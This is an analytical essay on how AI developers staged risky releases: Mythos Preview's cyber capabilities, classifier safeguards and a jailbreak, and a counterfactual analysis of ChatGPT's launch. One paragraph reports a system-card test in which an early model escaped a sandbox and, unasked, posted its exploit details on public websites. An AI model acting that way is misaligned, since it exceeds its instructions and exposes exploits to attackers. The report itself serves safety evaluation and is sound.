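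The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up over earlier models in a field already improving fast. The institute also found that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic reported similar limits in the system card. An early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the simulation had no active defenders, and the model failed on a simulated industrial system.

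This evidence is far stronger than what OpenAI had in February 2019, when it published hand-picked samples and reported no test of whether readers believed them. Anthropic gave old and new models the same task and counted the successes, which is close to what Jack Clark had come to think such claims require. Exploits are also easier to test than fake articles, because a researcher can confirm that an exploit works by running it, while a fake article does harm only if somebody believes it.

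Much of the evidence came from Anthropic itself, and outsiders couldn't check most of it in April. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify, and published hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can practically work out the document's contents from it. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the finding in April.

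Hashes guard against invented findings, but they don't show how serious the real ones are. To check severity, Anthropic hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so those reports may not represent the thousands of others.

### Misuse, rivals and the scaling policy

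Anthropic attributed the restriction largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models". The restricted release was meant to give defenders a head start. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic's researchers were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

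Anthropic limited the release for the same reason OpenAI gave in 2019, to allow time to prepare for misuse, but it explained better how people would use that time. OpenAI had hoped society would adjust to machine-written text, while Anthropic wanted software makers to fix specific flaws. They can do that, and each fix protects users even after other models catch up.

Computing capacity may also have played a part. When Anthropic released a similar model in June, it expected very high demand and planned to drop the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough capacity. But a shortage alone would call for a waiting list or a higher price, and wouldn't explain why Anthropic limited its partners to cybersecurity or gave them so much free use.

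In the April announcement, Anthropic did not mention the fear of starting a race, which was Dario Amodei's main reason for holding Claude back in 2022. It advertised what the model could do and gave access to Google, which builds a competing model. Google needed access for defense because billions of people use its browser and operating systems, but Anthropic would probably not have given it access if the aim were to keep a rival from learning what was possible. Anthropic also wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". It expected similar capabilities to spread soon, and treated this as a reason for defenders to hurry.

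Anthropic's own rules did not require the restriction either. The Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's framework for deciding what precautions its models need as they become more dangerous, and Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the third version, adopted earlier in 2026. Under this version, Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models, and if it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model changes the analysis. In the system card, Anthropic considered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It wrote in a footnote that the decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

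One can read the footnote as an admission that the policy failed to catch the most dangerous model Anthropic had made. A kinder reading is that the policy addresses catastrophes, and that Anthropic saw a wave of hacking as serious but different in kind. On either reading, the company's leaders restricted the model though no rule forced them to, so the decision is better evidence of their judgment than of the policy. It doesn't show whether the policy would make Anthropic delay a model while a rival was about to release a similar one.

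The system card also describes a danger that GPT-2 did not pose. In a test, researchers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Limiting which customers can use the model does little to prevent such behaviour, because it can happen inside the laboratory. Before letting its staff use the model widely in February, Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review, a precaution it had not taken before.

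### One model in two forms

Anthropic wrote in April that it eventually wanted everyone to be able to use models of this class, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June, it released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5, which had the safeguards, was released to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of them, went to the Glasswing partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the number of partners had grown that month from about 50 to roughly 200. Anthropic kept this arrangement for later versions, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

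| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, in and out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, for cybersecurity | $25 and $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone, with safeguards | $10 and $50 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted | $10 and $50 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone, with safeguards | $8 and $40 |
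| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research | $8 and $40 |

As a safeguard, classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If it does, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

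OpenAI had staged GPT-2 by size. Smaller models are worse at everything, so people with harmless uses had to wait as long for the best one as people who might misuse it. Anthropic gave the public its strongest model immediately but withheld the model's help on certain subjects. It could hardly have trained a version without the dangerous skill, because that skill had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Withholding help by subject affects most users little, but it is hard on legitimate specialists. At first, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model.

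One part of the plan resembles the staged release of GPT-2. In April Anthropic said it would first try its new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which would be less dangerous than Mythos if they failed. A developer can learn more from this than OpenAI could from the smaller versions of GPT-2, because people who try to get around a classifier on one model reveal weaknesses that the classifier may also have on the next.

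The weakness of these safeguards is that a classifier has to recognise every dangerous request. Before the June launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", but conceded that probably nobody could rule out such methods entirely.

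Within weeks, a jailbreak led the American government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. It restored access around 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic's confidence in June was evidently premature, at least by the government's standard. But it could withdraw the models while it worked on a remedy, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2.

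Anthropic later relaxed some of the restrictions. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the public model would now help find vulnerabilities in source code, though it would still block riskier requests. In October the company opened a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into it. By November organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 instead of waiting for Anthropic to select them.

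### Was this GPT-2 again?

Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two cases in *Claude Mythos*. He thought the concern about GPT-2 had been reasonable at the time but vague, since OpenAI didn't know what effects machine-written text would have. He saw a more specific danger in Mythos Preview, because a public release would have let anyone with a credit card obtain exploits for nearly all the world's important software. He expected chaos if that happened.

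He was right about that difference, but wrong to call Mythos the first model other than GPT-2 that its developer had initially withheld from the public entirely. OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 on the day of the announcement, and Anthropic had withheld all of Claude in 2022. The scale of the restricted release was new in 2026. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026), Paulo Carvão, a Harvard-affiliated technology writer, called the release a departure from how companies had released their best proprietary models.

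The Decoder echoed the old GPT-2 headline in its report on the British tests, asking whether Mythos was "really too dangerous to release" and noting that comparable models were probably not far behind. Anthropic could be suspected of seeking publicity, as OpenAI was in 2019. The developer Simon Willison sided with the company on the first day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

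Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the charge against the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly measuring how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally capable and that GPT-5.5 had reached the public without causing a disaster. Epoch AI found that several of the comparisons behind this argument used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

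The sceptics had a stronger case on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from it. Their lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE's result is weaker evidence than curl's, because recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already pointed to the right stretch of code.

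However, 21 notable organisations recorded many more serious flaws after the launch, and in May the number was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better at discovery mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered. Anthropic's headline figure of thousands of flaws was therefore impressive but poor evidence of how far the model surpassed its predecessors. The exploits were better evidence, and they had also worried Anthropic's researchers most.

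Mohammad Ahmad made a more moderate criticism in an article for The Conversation. WVU's piece about the article, *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat* (2026), adds in the rest of its title that the threat "doesn't rewrite the rules of the game". The British tests partly support him, since the institute gave defenders the familiar advice to install updates, control access and keep good records. Epoch AI was less reassuring, and thought wide availability would force organisations to repair flaws much faster than they were used to.

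Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly Anthropic had gone from a handful of users to a public version. In its April warning, Anthropic had said only that it needed better safeguards, and it built them before releasing Fable 5, so it kept to its announced plan. The speed would look suspicious if the warning had meant that the model would be dangerous for years. It is unclear whether nine weeks gave defenders enough time, and the jailbreak in June suggests that Anthropic left itself little margin. None of this shows what attackers would have done with an unrestricted Mythos Preview in April, because they never had it.

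### OpenAI's restrictions and the joint statement

By June OpenAI had a similar system for its own models with strong hacking skills. Axios reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI did not necessarily copy this from Anthropic. It had been vetting GPT-3's customers since 2020, and both companies needed to help people who defend computers without helping people who attack them.

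That makes restricted release weak evidence of anything distinctive about Anthropic's founders. In 2022 Amodei waited while Sam Altman launched ChatGPT, but in 2026 both their companies limited access to the same kind of capability. Anthropic was perhaps stricter, since it withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public at first, but it also had the stronger model. In August both companies backed an open letter calling for urgent work on cyber defence. The signatories predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, and urged people to use "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

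On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography on which internet security depends. Ordinary software updates can't repair such flaws. The companies had told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

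Anthropic doesn't keep all such work secret. In July it published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use. The December case differs in that people rely on the cryptography involved.

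OpenAI had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" for GPT-2, although nobody could repair readers' trust in text. The term fits the December case much better because the American government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, offer a replacement. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can't check that without the methods, but the government had already referred to the discoveries three days earlier, when it called for a faster move to the new standards.

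Even so, every other capable laboratory could learn from the announcement that there was something to find. The companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs" and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument suits companies that want to continue the research, but their own experience supports it, since two laboratories had found weaknesses independently within a few months. In 2019, after failing to learn who else was close to copying GPT-2, OpenAI recommended that AI developers talk to one another before publishing. Anthropic and OpenAI have now done that, but they can't know whether a third laboratory will find the same weaknesses before everyone else has changed their cryptography.

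## What these cases imply about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost two years after Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had left the company, so none of them had a say in the decision. One can only infer what they would have done from the cases of GPT-2, GPT-3, Claude and Mythos, which suggest different answers.

### How OpenAI released it

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website and called it a research preview. Users exchanged messages with the model, which stayed on OpenAI's computers. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both user and assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. The trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI trained a second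 model to predict these rankings and used its scores to adjust the chatbot, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The post illustrated the result with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, replied that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

ChatGPT's underlying technology was not new. OpenAI's Jan Leike said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year, as Heaven reported in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, and his colleague John Schulman attributed the improvement to accessibility. Developers could also use davinci-003, a close relative in the GPT-3.5 series, which VentureBeat covered in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*.

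Sam Altman later wondered why none of OpenAI's customers had built such a chatbot first. OpenAI's own rules may be part of the reason. In 2020 the company considered an application especially risky if it let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt, a description that broadly fits ChatGPT.

OpenAI's main stated reason for releasing ChatGPT was to get feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. It was particularly interested in harmful outputs that came up when nobody was trying to provoke them. It hoped that "an accessible interface" would bring out problems it didn't know about, and offered up to $500 in API credits for useful reports. It also described ChatGPT as the latest step in its policy of iterative deployment. Eleven days after the release, Greg Brockman wrote in a post quoted in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* that OpenAI believed in "shipping early & often". He added that the chatbot was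 not yet ready to be relied on for anything important.

Getting feedback is a good reason to let outsiders use a model, but a weaker reason to release it to everyone on the first day. A few thousand users would have found most of the ordinary failures, and OpenAI already knew the main ones. It warned in the post that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. A filter blocked or flagged some unsafe content, but OpenAI expected it to miss some. Unlike the GPT-2 announcement, the post didn't list likely misuses. It also didn't mention competitors.

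### The seven factors of 2019

In May 2019 OpenAI named seven factors behind its decision to release the second-smallest GPT-2 model. The same factors can be applied to ChatGPT as it was at launch.

| Factor | ChatGPT in November 2022 | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| How easily users can generate coherent text | Anyone could do it on a website, with no technical skill | Caution |
| How much work a human still has to do | Much less than with GPT-2, though someone had to check the facts | Caution |
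| Replication and publication by others | Rivals had similar chatbots but had not released them widely | Unclear |
| How people already use such models | More than two years of monitored API use, including some serious abuse | Release |
| Proofs of concept for misuse | Readers had trouble telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones | Caution |
| Demand for beneficial uses | Strong among developers, unknown among the public | Release |
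| Views of experts and people with a stake | Paid testers, but little sign of wider consultation | Caution |

OpenAI argued in 2019 that withholding a model achieves little if others are about to publish one. In late 2022, the companies best able to build a chatbot were mostly waiting to release one. DeepMind had recently decided for safety reasons not to release its chatbot Sparrow, and Google was offering its model LaMDA only in a test environment, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Delaying ChatGPT would therefore have achieved more, because nobody else was about to give the public a similar chatbot, though OpenAI could not have known how long the other companies would wait.

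The API evidence is the best argument in the table for release, but it came from a different group of users. Developers' applications had to pass a review, and OpenAI could hold developers responsible for what their customers did, whereas people signed up for ChatGPT without any review.

*More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reports that a million people had signed up for ChatGPT within about a week. Before the launch, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). OpenAI's reason for releasing ChatGPT therefore can't have been that it knew millions of people wanted it.

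OpenAI consulted people less about ChatGPT than it had about GPT-2 in 2019, when it asked outsiders to comment on drafts and shared the larger models with four partner groups. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*). According to the account that Willison quoted, many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch. Schools also had a stake, since Solaiman and colleagues had mentioned education in 2019 as a field that might need better ways to recognise machine-written text.

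Four factors favour caution and two favour release, but OpenAI never said how much weight each deserved, so counting them doesn't settle whether ChatGPT should have been released. Releasing it was justifiable if evidence of actual harm mattered most, but not if ease of use did.

### What the factors leave out

OpenAI's list omits whether a developer can reverse a release. In 2019 OpenAI was publishing GPT-2's weights and could not get them back. With ChatGPT, it could have changed the model, limited it or closed the website on the evening of the launch. A developer that can reverse a release can accept much more uncertainty, and this is probably the best defence of OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT.

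This defence applies to the risk of misuse but not to the risk of starting a race between AI companies. If OpenAI had closed ChatGPT after a week, Google would still have known that a million people wanted a chatbot.

The other large change was ease of use, which Solaiman and colleagues had warned about. They thought it was still hard to get GPT-2 to write convincing messages without a person checking them, and that this difficulty would encourage someone to build a public service for producing synthetic text at scale. They compared such a service to the DeepFakes app and to LOIC, a tool for flooding websites with traffic, because both let unskilled people do harm. They called this "a substantial threat" but couldn't predict when it would arrive.

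In some respects OpenAI built that service itself three years later. But ChatGPT gave one person one reply at a time, so a spammer who needed 10,000 messages would have been better off with the API, which was already open. ChatGPT mattered more for people who could not program and wanted a single piece of text, such as a student with an essay due or a fraudster writing one letter. OpenAI could also see what they typed. The 2019 warning therefore supports limiting and monitoring ChatGPT more clearly than it supports keeping it from the public.

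Solaiman and colleagues also recalled Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft removed from Twitter after internet trolls taught it to post offensive messages. They concluded that designers of future products would need to expect malicious users. OpenAI tried to prepare for such users with its filter and its training against harmful answers. Clark co-wrote the report, so he at least had considered what happens when a company releases a chatbot to the public.

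### What Anthropic's founders might have done

The case for a delay rests mainly on Claude. A few months before Altman released ChatGPT, Dario Amodei held Claude back because he feared a race. His reason applies almost exactly to ChatGPT, which would also show everyone else what a good chatbot could do.

But in March 2023 Anthropic said it was releasing Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Judged by that gap, ChatGPT was a fairly safe release, because developers could already use nearly the same model. Amodei's own explanation is about what a release reveals to rivals, and by that standard ChatGPT was about as bad as a release could be. The two explanations lead to the same conclusion about Claude, which was both unseen and more capable than the public models, but to different conclusions about ChatGPT.

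DeepMind's and Google's restraint also makes Amodei's look less unusual. Both companies were keeping chatbots from the general public in autumn 2022, and neither employed Anthropic's founders. They may have had other reasons to wait, such as protecting their reputations, but a company did not have to be unusually afraid of a race to hold back a chatbot then.

A limited release is consistent with more of these cases. OpenAI gave GPT-2's larger versions to partners first and admitted GPT-3's users from a waiting list, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The founders could have treated ChatGPT the same way, perhaps starting with researchers and teachers and letting in more people as the filter improved. OpenAI would still have got its feedback. A limited release would also have suited Clark, who wanted the field to try several kinds of release while mistakes did little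 harm.

This idea is weak because a waiting list doesn't keep a model's abilities secret. GPT-3's users needed OpenAI's approval, and they still filled Twitter with its output within weeks. A few thousand people with ChatGPT would have done the same, and Google would have drawn the same conclusions as it did from the public release. Limited access makes sense for someone worried about misuse, but by 2022 Amodei's stated worry was a race.

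Mythos is also an imperfect guide, because Anthropic gave the head start to software companies with specific flaws to fix. It is harder to say who would have used a head start on ChatGPT, or for what, though schools might have rewritten some assignments. And Anthropic limited Mythos more than three years after the race began, when it was too late to prevent it.

It is also quite possible that the founders would have launched ChatGPT much as OpenAI did. The model was not much more capable than what developers already had, it stayed under OpenAI's control, and its training had reduced harmful answers. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, which carried the three future founders' names, listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the possible benefits. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that what the dangers of AI really are is "an empirical question". He was explaining why Anthropic builds powerful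 models, but the same attitude could lead someone to release a chatbot to real users.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to be a sensation, either. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, told Heaven that the company hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". The founders would have had to foresee what their colleagues did not to delay a small research preview for fear of a race. Amodei says he did see that Claude could start one, but he said so after ChatGPT had shown that a chatbot could. According to Perrigo, Claude was also far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, whereas OpenAI's staff had known GPT-3.5 for months and already had the stronger GPT-4.

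### Publicity in 2019, silence in 2022

A forecaster who knew only about GPT-2 would have expected the founders to publicize ChatGPT early, with samples, a list of dangers and a briefing for journalists, and then to give people access gradually. One who knew only about Claude would have expected them to say nothing. The two policies conflict because publicity helps the public prepare for misuse but also helps rivals learn what to build.

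Heaven writes that OpenAI launched ChatGPT "with zero fanfare", but it gave everyone access at once. The launch was quieter than the GPT-2 announcement and far more open than either precedent.

Anthropic's founders were cautious in both cases, but the two kinds of caution would have led to different launches of ChatGPT. Claude deserves more weight than GPT-2 because it was the same kind of product as ChatGPT, in the same year, and Dario Amodei was in charge. On that evidence, he would most likely have wanted to keep quiet about ChatGPT and delay its release. Clark is harder to predict. Up to 2022, he had publicly explained risky models to journalists and lawmakers, which suggests he would have favored an announcement and a slow release. There is too little on the record to guess what Daniela Amodei would have wanted.

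### A worked example with invented numbers

Numbers make it easier to see how much each case contributes to the argument. All the numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose someone who knows nothing about these releases thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic's founders would be willing to hold back a leading model even if doing so hurt their own interests. Out of 100 equally likely histories, the founders would be willing to do this in 50.

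Suppose people with the trait had a 0.8 probability of staging the release of GPT-2, and people without it had a 0.6 probability. The founders then stage it in 40 of the 50 histories where they have the trait and in 30 of the 50 where they don't. Since OpenAI did stage the release, only these 70 histories are still possible. The founders have the trait in 40 of them, or 57 per cent.

If people with the trait would have held back Claude with probability 0.6, and people without it with probability 0.3, then Claude is held back in 24 of the 40 histories with the trait and 9 of the 30 without it. The founders have the trait in 24 of those 33 histories, or 73 per cent.

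They would also have needed to get their way. If they had stayed at OpenAI and had a 40 per cent chance of getting their way, the chance that they would have delayed ChatGPT would be 0.73 × 0.4, or about 29 per cent.

GPT-2 moves the figure by only 7 points because the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.8 to 0.6, is small. If everyone would have staged the release, with or without the trait, we could learn nothing about the founders from the staging. A second probability as high as 0.6 is reasonable because Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever signed the same announcement and stayed at OpenAI. Withholding GPT-2 also cost the company no revenue, and its staff wanted the practice. For GPT-2 alone to raise the figure to 73 per cent, the 0.6 would have to fall to 0.3, and it is hard to believe that so few people without the trait would have gone along with the plan.

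The four who stayed at OpenAI may still have had the trait. OpenAI credited more than 80 people in ChatGPT's launch post, including Brockman, but none of the seven who had signed the GPT-2 announcement. Some of the four may have had doubts about ChatGPT too. If they had the trait, their signatures would be less useful for estimating what people without it would have done, and the 0.6 could be somewhat too high.

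The ratio for Claude is two to one because holding it back probably cost Anthropic something. But Toner and her co-authors note in their paper on costly signals for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that signals can be "inadvertently costly". If Amodei didn't foresee in 2022 how much a chatbot could earn, the ratio should be lower.

The example assumes that the two observations are independent once we know whether the founders have the trait, but they may not be. The founders belonged to a circle of people worried about AI who respected caution, and wanting that respect could have encouraged them to hold back both models even without the trait. Suppose that people without the trait who staged GPT-2 would have held back Claude with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.3. Then 12 histories without the trait remain instead of 9, and the probability that the founders have the trait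 falls from 73 to 67 per cent.

A sceptic could also discount Amodei's account of 2022 because his co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic's systems for serving customers were underdeveloped. If there was an even chance that practical problems would have prevented a summer launch whatever Amodei wanted, the probability of holding back Claude rises to 0.8 with the trait (0.5 plus half of 0.6) and to 0.65 without it (0.5 plus half of 0.3). These probabilities are much closer together, so the delay is weaker evidence of the trait, and the final figure is 62 per cent.

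| Change to the example | Founders have the trait | Chance that they delay ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 29% |
| The two observations share a cause | 67% | 27% |
| Practical problems might have stopped Claude anyway | 62% | 25% |
| Both of these changes | 60% | 24% |
| Claude left out altogether | 57% | 23% |
| Only 70% of people with the trait would have objected to ChatGPT | 73% | 20% |
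| A 20% chance of prevailing inside OpenAI | 73% | 15% |
| A 60% chance of prevailing inside OpenAI | 73% | 44% |

Doubts about the founders' character have little effect on the answer. Ignoring the Claude case completely lowers it by only 6 points. Their chance of prevailing matters far more, but the GPT-2 and Claude cases provide little evidence about it, because the future founders and their colleagues agreed in 2019, and Amodei ran his own company in 2022.

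The evidence about OpenAI itself suggests they would have had a hard time. Perrigo reports that Amodei distrusted both Altman and Brockman, according to one person who spoke to him in 2020. Altman also tended to respond to competition by moving faster. In an October 2022 email that Willison quotes, he wanted to release an open model before a competitor did. And if even the board wasn't told about ChatGPT, a worried vice-president might have heard about it too late to object.

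On the other hand, the founders would have had allies. Perrigo writes that Amodei left with six senior colleagues and that seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. Fourteen people, several of whom had built GPT-3, could have made a launch difficult if they had opposed it together. A 40 per cent chance of prevailing is defensible, but so is 20 per cent. If Amodei had been OpenAI's chief executive, he would presumably have prevailed, and the chance of a delay would be close to the full 73 per cent.

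The calculation also leaves out delays that would have happened for reasons other than safety. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been no rumours of Claude to hurry Altman in November 2022. OpenAI might then have released its first chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, even if Amodei had never objected to an earlier release.
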